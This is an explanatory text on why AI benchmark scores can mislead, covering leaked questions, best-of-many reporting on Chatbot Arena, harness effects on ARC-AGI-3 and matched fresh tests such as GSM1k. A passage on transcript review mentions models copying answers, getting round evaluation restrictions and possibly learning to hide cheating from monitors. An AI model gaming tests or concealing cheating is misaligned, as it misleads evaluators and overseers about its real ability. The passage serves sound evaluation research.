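Evaluators can stop an agent from looking up answers by isolating it from the internet and from the project's later history. For SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, hid each project's history and blocked several GitHub addresses, but not the rest of the internet. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 separate environments, built from 2.3 terabytes of files, and warns that stronger models may still get round the restrictions. Isolation also makes the test less realistic, because programmers normally look things up. Jain prefers tasks from private projects, where agents can use their normal tools without finding the answer.

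Hidden tests and held-out cases make it harder to fit a solution to the checks, as long as they stay hidden. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, apparently recalled rules from tests that were available online. More thorough tests can catch more wrong solutions (lower FP), but they may also reject more correct ones (higher FN). In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the extra tests written by a language model rejected the reference solution. Anyone who adds tests therefore needs to run them on known correct solutions, preferably several different ones, because a test that accepts one may still reject other valid approaches.

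Writing new tests for each solution is expensive. Yao and colleagues spent $4,037 on a cheaper version of their method, which writes tests for a few solutions per task and reuses them on the others. They put the saving at 84.6%, so the full method would have cost about $26,000 for the same 2,931 solutions, or about $9 each. The cheaper version found 72% of the solutions that the full method rejected, but the full method confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's rejections.

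Evaluators can also read the transcript of each attempt, which may reveal a copied answer that no test of the finished program could detect. AI models can do most of the reading, but they make mistakes, and the model being tested might learn to hide its cheating. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, since this reduces the pressure to conceal cheating. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

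Human review is slow and doesn't remove all disagreement, as the two estimates for SWE-bench Pro show. The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which Rajan says took 404 hours of engineers' time. When Rajan tested 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 still accepted a solution that behaved differently from the reference. People can also grade the finished work themselves and consider things that tests miss, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, but they would have to repeat this for every new model. Publishing a score under more than one counting rule, as METR did, takes almost no extra work once evaluators have identified the doubtful attempts.

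## Choosing which scores to publish

Even if the questions are secret and the grader is accurate, a published score can be too high because somebody picked it from a larger set of results. A developer can test many versions of a model and announce only the best, or test one model under several settings and report only the best result. On the best-known chatbot leaderboard, luck alone could have added 10 to 20 rating points for the companies that tested the most versions. Settings can matter far more. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day, with different software around it.

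### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1,200. Their measured ratings vary independently around 1,200, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so if the developer publishes only that rating, it will typically be about 1,215.

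| Variants tested | Average excess in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

None of the ten measurements is biased. If the developer published them all, their average would be close to 1,200, and a new test of the winner would also give 1,200 on average.

When the variants differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(400 + 100) ≈ 22.4, and the best of ten scores about 34 points above the average variant. By the shrinkage formula, 80% of this lead, or about 28 points, is ability, and about 7 points are luck.

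### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, which gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and sets the probability that it beats model *j* at π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). It reports the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 15 points means winning about 52% of votes and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

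*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names and published only the results they wanted. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. They identified the variants by asking each model who had made it, so the counts are approximate. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

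*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the scores of two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, submitted to LMArena to see how much a developer could gain. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the two confidence intervals overlap. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, close to the 10 in the example above. But a developer who can withdraw the lower score can still publish the higher one.

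Singh and colleagues also simulated a family of variants and found that testing 20 raised the best rating by about 50 points. An earlier version of the paper claimed more than 100 points, and LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the ratings vary. LMArena put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would be rated about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27, so most of the gain would have come from real differences between the variants.

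LMArena considers finding the better variant a benefit of testing and says the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a winner's rating is 15 points too high after 1,200 votes, and the site keeps those votes and adds 3,600 new ones, the average excess falls to about 4 points, a quarter of the original. The rating is therefore least reliable at launch, when it attracts the most attention.

### Unequal access to Arena data

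Private tests also give developers data. Companies that run their own models see every question visitors ask those models, so testing more variants gets them more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of all comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

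LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any developer may test variants if there is capacity. It also said that open models had a 40.9% share, not the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. This dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

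More data helps because visitors repeat questions. Of the questions Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the Arena, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than one from Llama 3.1 8B.

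| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If visitors voted as GPT-4o did, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would add about 200 rating points, far more than luck could. LMArena pointed out that no one can draw certain conclusions about its leaderboard from the experiment, because it involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings, but training on Arena data could weaken it by teaching a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

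The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they look, because a model could get better at open-ended questions in general without improving on a multiple-choice test. Open-ended questions from a source other than the Arena would have been a better second test.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1,417, which put Maverick in second place on the leaderboard. The rating was for "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison at first overlooked this phrase and assumed that the two models were the same.

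The Arena's operators then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In these, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

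Meta said it had been experimenting with different versions and that the one it entered in the Arena was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". However, nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result did not apply to the model readers could download.

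Luck probably explains little of the fall. Choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 20 points, and in Cohere's tests only nine models fell within a gap of 38 points. The main problem was that the published rating belonged to a different model, so more votes would not have corrected it.

Arena has since changed its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a model's early release on the site to count towards a rating at launch must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. Arena removes the rating if the two differ. It marks ratings from private tests as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's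 score and to limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three.

### How much the settings matter

A developer with only one model can still choose among results, because a benchmark score also depends on how the tester runs the model. The harness, for example, determines which tools the model can use and what instructions it receives. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For comparison, the best published score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it. Epoch AI found that the harness affects weaker models most.

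Other settings matter less on simple tests. With different prompts and levels of randomness, one OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions. Epoch AI saw a similar range when it repeated the test without changing anything, so the settings may have had no effect. A developer could still overstate the model's ability by running the test several times and reporting only the 80%, just as it could by picking the best of ten variants.

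A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. When Epoch AI compared hosts, some cut answers short or returned errors, which it counted as failures. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own developer interface and a common alternative. A low score for a rival's model may therefore result from how the model was hosted or accessed rather than from its ability.

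Epoch AI sees a use for both common and customised harnesses. A common harness makes models easier to compare, while leading commercial products give a better idea of the most that current systems can do. But adjusting the harness for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark. For SWE-bench Pro, CAIS runs every model in the same basic harness, which gives the model a command line and no specialised tools.

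### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The same choice produced the two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is the latest in a series of reasoning tests from the non-profit ARC Prize. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

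| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories instead of relying on the notes alone. Runs with the adapter were cheaper at every level of effort, costing about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

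ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like score because models from other companies face the same conditions. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under them, so the improvement is 55 points. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which makes the improvement look like 92 points. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake.

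The case for the Provider Adapter is that people use the model with these features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. By OpenAI's own measurement, changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Testing models under identical conditions can therefore put a model at a disadvantage if its training relied on a feature that the harness removes.

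For a customer choosing software for long tasks, the second figure is probably more relevant, since any developer can switch on the same features. But it is poor evidence that Astra is better than a rival tested without comparable help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, an older model can also get a nearly perfect score with enough help.

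The 99.9% is also the best of six results, each from a single run. The six average 98.3% and don't rise steadily with effort, so some of the difference may be luck. The harness makes a much larger difference, 36 points at maximum effort.

### Disclosure rules

A developer who reports a best result should state how many variants, settings and runs it came from, and preferably publish all the scores. Readers could then estimate how much luck raised the best score, as in the ten-variant example. With a fixed set of questions, this estimate would usually be an upper limit, because similar models tend to be lucky on the same questions. Testing the chosen model again on new questions or with new votes would remove the need for an estimate.

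Anyone publishing a score should also name the exact model, harness and reasoning effort. Arena already includes the harness in the names of some coding entries, such as "codex-harness", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. ARC Prize has promised to label results from its two harnesses separately, and its testing policy requires it to explain why it leaves out any effort level. The policy also stops sponsors from delaying results. A developer comparing its model with a rival's should run both in the same harness, or report each model's results in both a common harness and that model's own harness.

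Developers should also record corrections to the scores they publish. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. A draft sent to journalists gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, but the published post used a figure close to the higher result at high effort. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed.

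Full reporting can be expensive. At retail prices, the 12 Astra runs cost about $359,000 in total, and each exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy. But a developer can state how many results it already has, and which one it chose to publish, at almost no cost.

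## How much scores fall on fresh questions of similar difficulty

Testing a model on new questions that match a benchmark in kind and difficulty can show whether its score depended partly on the original questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, gave 63 models new school mathematics problems matched in this way. The largest drop was 8 percentage points, and the strongest models of the time lost almost nothing. Comparisons between one year's mathematics contest and the next have suggested larger drops, but the later questions may have been harder, and with only 30 questions a 15-point drop can be due to chance.

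### Checking that the new questions are no harder

The image-classifier replications came out harder than the originals even though the researchers had repeated the original procedure. Anyone who writes a fresh test therefore needs evidence that it is equally hard. There are four common precautions:

1. Give the writers the original instructions, or examples from the original benchmark.
2. Match features that can be counted, such as the number of steps in a solution.
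3. Ask people to attempt both sets, and compare how many questions they solve.
4. Run both sets on older models that cannot have seen the original benchmark.

The last check is the most direct, because a model that has seen neither set can lose points only through difficulty or chance. Suppose an older model scores 50% on the original questions and 47% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 72%. The new questions seem to be about 3 points harder, which leaves about 5 points of the recent model's drop unexplained. This estimate is rough because harder questions may not lower both models' scores equally. The method also works only if the older model can solve a fair share of the questions.

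### How large a gap chance can produce

Even two equally hard tests rarely give the same score. If a model would answer a fraction *p* of all such questions correctly, and the tests have *n*₁ and *n*₂ questions, then in 95% of cases the two scores differ by less than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂).

For a model with a true rate of 80% and two tests of equal size, this gives the following limits:

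| Questions in each test | Difference that chance can produce |
|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points |
| 100 | 11 points |
| 300 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.0 points |

Asking a model the same question many times averages out the randomness in its answers but doesn't add any questions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses 50 answers to each contest problem but treats problems, not answers, as the units in its significance tests.

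Testing more models doesn't solve the problem either, because they all face the same questions. If a 30-question contest happens to contain three extra problems that no model can solve, all the scores fall by 10 points. This shared luck largely cancels when we compare models. If one model loses 12 points and another loses 2 on the same pair of tests, the difference between them is better evidence than either drop.

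### The GSM1k study

By June 2024, developers were reporting scores above 95% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test from 2021. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wanted to know how much of this came from familiarity with the questions. The company spent about $180,000 on a matching test, GSM1k, which people wrote without help from language models.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps, so that the mix of solution lengths matched the original. Other workers solved each of the resulting 2,108 problems without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. That left 1,419, of which 1,375 passed a quality audit. Arithmetic with large numbers is harder for models, so the team discarded more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 in the final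 test.

The checks on difficulty were reassuring but not very sensitive. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. With so few people, the difference has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could be slightly easier or slightly harder. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on older data, did about equally well on both tests, but GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either, too few to show which is harder. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus provide better evidence. They scored slightly higher on GSM1k, which would be unlikely if its problems were much harder.

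The table shows results from the final version of the paper, including the largest drop and the largest rise.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
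| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Of the 63 models, 52 scored lower on GSM1k, but the median drop was only 1.7 points. The paper describes its significance tests as two-sided, but its reported p-values are one-sided, which makes the drops look more certain than they are. On a two-sided test at the 5% level, 17 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and 2 did significantly better. Chance alone would produce about 3 significant results in total.

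Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral lost points in almost every version and size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so less consistently. Zhang and colleagues also tested some little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard, and many of these did substantially worse on GSM1k. The researchers regard this as evidence of Goodhart's law.

The drop for a single model can depend heavily on the prompt. The main results used a prompt with five solved examples from GSM8K's training questions. With a second prompt, which used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while Math-Shepherd's stayed above 7. One of DeepSeek's mathematics models scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. Its GSM1k score was 3.1 points higher than its GSM8K score with the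 first prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second. The automatic grader marks answers in an unexpected format as wrong, which could have hidden the drop under the first prompt. The broad pattern among model families was similar under both prompts, so it deserves more confidence than any one model's figure.

### How much of the improvement was real

The paper doesn't report what share of the gain carried over to the fresh questions, but that share can be calculated from the published scores. The table compares each of four models with an earlier or less specialised model from the same line.

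| Comparison | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on GSM1k | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 to Phi-2 | 24.2 | 23.0 | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B | 36.1 | 33.2 | 92% |
| Mistral 7B to Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 39.0 | 90% |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 26.5 | 26.2 | 99% |

All four shares are high, but each has a standard error of roughly 6 to 11 percentage points, so the differences between the rows mean little. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest drop of all 63 models, yet about nine-tenths of its improvement over Mistral 7B also appeared on fresh questions. Phi-2 dropped about 6 points and Phi-1.5 dropped 5, so nearly all of Phi-2's gain over Phi-1.5 remained.

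In every row, the model that scored higher on GSM8K also scored higher on GSM1k. Comparisons between models in different rows were less reliable. Math-Shepherd scored slightly higher than Llama 3 70B on GSM8K (82.6% against 81.7%) but clearly lower on GSM1k (75.4% against 80.6%). GSM8K also understated how often Math-Shepherd makes mistakes, since its error rate was 17% on the old questions and 25% on the new ones.

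### Familiarity with the original questions

To find out whether leaked questions explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model considered the text of GSM8K's test questions. For a text of *c* characters, divided into tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, they calculated

familiarity = (1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | the tokens before it).

Dividing by the number of characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. Each extra point that a model's score dropped went with a rise of about 0.012 in this measure, which makes a 200-character question about 11 times as probable.

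The link was loose, however. The rank correlation between familiarity and the size of the drop was 0.36, which means that familiarity accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how the drops rank. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would imply a much stronger link.)

Some models also don't fit the explanation. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest familiarity and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but fairly low familiarity. Its developers trained it with a reward model that judged each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on the right reasoning for GSM8K problems but not the questions themselves. The Llemma models had high familiarity and almost no drop, although their developers found a few GSM8K problems in the training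 data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores may also have dropped because developers kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K, or trained on material similar to it. Similar material would produce a drop only if it resembled GSM8K more closely than GSM1k does.

### New contests as fresh tests

Writing a matched test takes a lot of work, but mathematics contests produce new problems every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on each new contest within a few days of it. It also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT, to look for signs that models had already seen the older contests.

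Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. If contestants at a given percentile scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher in 2024 than expected, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. On HMMT, the excess was much smaller. They conclude that AIME 2024 had leaked into the training of most leading models, and that HMMT was less affected because it is less well known.

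Chance can produce an excess of 10 to 20 points when there are only 30 problems a year. The fact that many models showed this excess does little to rule out chance, because they all answered the same problems. The 2024 contest may have contained more problems of a kind that is easier for models than for people. QwQ's excess is harder to explain this way, because it was much larger than that of other models on the same problems.

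A new contest can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem online. Most were easy, and the researchers don't think they affected the overall results.

The published margins of error are probably too narrow for judging performance on other contests. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on 130 problems from four contests, with a margin of 2.4 points. But that margin was calculated as if the four answers to each problem were independent results. If a model tends to get the same problems right each time, the true margin could be up to twice as wide.

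By 2026, AIME and HMMT had become too easy to separate the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the same project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both of that year's contests. The contests took place in February and the model came out in April, so its developers could have trained on the problems. The Putnam competition of December 2025 is a stricter test, because the organisers accepted solutions from AI systems that were available at the time. The best system, DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale running in a harness designed for proofs, received 86% from the official jury, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. The competition has only 12 problems and there is no matched older contest to compare them with, so we can't use the result to estimate how much scores fall, but it does show that a high score didn't depend on having seen the questions.

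Newer models show a similar pattern on science contests. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, all released between December 2025 and May 2026, on the international physics and chemistry olympiads of July 2025 and July 2026. Memorised questions should have helped only with the 2025 contests, yet all 14 models scored higher on the 2026 contests in both subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rose from 29.45 to 29.75 out of 30 in physics and from 48.95 to 54.18 out of 60 in chemistry.

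This comparison can't rule out a leak. For the 2025 papers, every model received a text version of the questions, but for the 2026 papers, models that could read images received the original pages. The automatic grading was also stricter in 2026, and the contests may have differed in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues don't treat the 2026 results as proof that the questions were new to the models, because a company can update a model without changing its name. They make a limited exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stable version dates from June 2025. On the contests held the following month, human experts gave it 24.1 out of 30 in physics and 36.7 out of 60 in chemistry, just above the gold-medal thresholds of 23.4 and 36.6.

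### Tests that renew their questions

LiveCodeBench does something similar for programming. It keeps adding problems from competition websites and records when each one appeared (*SOD*, 2026), so testers can use only the problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench renews its questions in several subjects, including mathematics, coding and data analysis.

When problems are dated, testers can also compare a model's scores on those published before and after its training data ends. A sudden fall at that date suggests that the model had seen the earlier problems, but the later ones could also be harder. Comparing models with different end dates can separate these explanations. If one model's data ends in March and another's in September, leaked problems should make the first model's score fall in March and the second's in September. Harder problems should make both scores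 fall in the same month.

Replacing a benchmark's questions each year makes scores from different years hard to compare. To measure progress, the maintainers have to run older models on the new questions as well. MathArena's maintainers reduce this work by retiring old models and estimating their missing scores statistically, so the long-run trend depends on those estimates.

### Public and private code in SWE-bench Pro

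Another way to look for a drop is to test models on private questions. At its release in September 2025, SWE-bench Pro had 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks from startups' private code. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), both leading models did worse on the startups' code than on the public tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | Private commercial tasks | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
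|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | −0.5 to 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 3.0 to 13.4 |

The intervals, which follow from the sizes of the two sets, show that the drop for Claude Opus 4.1 could be chance. (The announcement also gives public scores of 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 23.3% for GPT-5, which would make little difference.)

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the tasks are grouped by project and some projects are much harder than others. The public tasks come from 11 projects and the private ones from 18. Scale AI found that every model solved less than 10% of the tasks in some projects, while some models solved more than half in others. If a model's success rate varied between projects with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of projects would raise the standard error of GPT-5's drop from about 2.7 points to 4.7, and its 8.2-point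 drop would no longer be statistically significant.

Scale AI calls the private result a more realistic measure of how well models generalise, and it may well be a better guide for a company with private code. But it is weak evidence of overfitting to the benchmark, because both models existed before SWE-bench Pro did, so nobody could have tuned them to its public tasks. They may have seen the public projects' code, although Scale AI chose projects whose licences it expected to keep them out of training data. The startups' code may also be harder to work on, perhaps because it has less documentation or uses languages that models handle less well.

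Comparing the public and private scores would be more informative now, because developers have had months to prepare for the public tasks. The best public score had reached 80.3% by July 2026. If the private score had risen by a similar amount, the improvement would extend to unfamiliar code. The original difference in difficulty between the two sets would not fully explain a much smaller rise.

### Where drops are large and what causes them

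The clearest drops are in small and medium-sized open models, the worst of which scored 6 to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The AIME comparison suggests larger drops, but is much less certain. Leading models lost little or nothing on GSM1k, and current leading models do well on contests too recent to be in their training data.

The training data of leading models may still have included the test questions. By the earlier formula for contamination, a leak that adds 6 points to the score of a model with a true rate of 50% would add only 1 point for a model with a true rate of 92%, where it would be much harder to detect.

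Zhang and colleagues also lean towards this explanation. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop, and they doubt that the company had protected only its largest model from leaks. Their results end in July 2024, but models have continued to be exposed to test questions since then. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that ERNIE recited most of GSM8K.

Leaked test questions, choosing the version with the best score, harder new questions and bad luck can each cause a 5-point drop on fresh questions, so the drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Testing older models can help rule out harder questions, and larger tests reduce the role of luck. Distinguishing leaks from selection requires evidence from the model or its training data, such as whether the model can recite the questions.

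The absence of a drop also doesn't prove broader skill, as the parallel form in the 1991 school study showed. GSM1k's writers matched GSM8K as closely as they could, so a model trained on thousands of similar word problems could do equally well on both and still struggle with school mathematics in another form.

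## When gains on one benchmark carry over to other tasks

Testing a model on new questions shows whether its score depended on the original ones, but most people want a model for tasks that differ from the benchmark in other ways too. Whether an improvement carries over to those tasks depends on how different they are and on what produced the improvement. Image models improved almost in step on ImageNet and on new photographs of the same kinds of object, but less than a third of their later ImageNet gains carried over to six practical image collections. Language models' scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, but developers train for many tests at once, so this alone doesn't show that training for one test helps with another.

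### A straight line between two tests

An image model's accuracy on changed data can often be predicted closely from its accuracy on the original test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as logistic regression to modern neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data that differed, such as satellite images from later years.

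They compared the two accuracies on a probit scale, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale the results usually lay close to a straight line. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

| Original test | Changed test | Models | *R*² |
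|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later replication of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The replication by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

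Scores on the two tests can differ even when the line fits well. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, a model with 84.1% on the original test scores 75.8% on the changed one, and a model with 97.7% scores 91.9%. Both models lose accuracy, but the better model's lead grows from 13.6 points to 16.1. By the measure used for the school tests, about 120% of its lead carries over.

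Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple setting with two classes. The features of one class average μ and those of the other average −μ, with random variation of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the features by a list of weights *w* and adds them up. Its accuracy on the probit scale is

*m* = *w*·μ / (σ‖*w*‖),

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Now let the data change. The averages shrink or grow by a factor α and move a distance β in a random direction Δ, and the variation changes by a factor γ. The new accuracy is

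*m*′ = (α/γ)*m* + (β/(γσ)) × (*w*·Δ / ‖*w*‖).

The last term depends on how closely the weights align with the direction of the change. With *d* features, two unrelated directions overlap by about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. The term is therefore close to zero, and every classifier lies near a line with slope α/γ, whichever method produced it.

The derivation also implies that a model can lie above the line if its earlier training contained information about the change, because its weights are then related to Δ. The line can also fail if the variation changes by different amounts in different directions. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. *R*² was only 0.44 with equal noise in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

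### Effective robustness

If accuracy on changed data normally rises with accuracy on the original test, a higher score on the changed data doesn't by itself show that a model copes better with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. They write β(*x*) for the accuracy on changed data that an ordinary model with original accuracy *x* would have, and define

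effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − β(original accuracy).

Suppose model A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the changed one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with A's original score would get 67% on the changed test, and those with B's would get 80%, then A's effective robustness is +8 points and B's is −4. B is still slightly more accurate on the changed test, but only because it is better at the task in general.

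Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Most techniques for making models more robust gave no effective robustness to natural changes, such as a different source of photographs. Robustness to artificial changes, such as blur or digital noise, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

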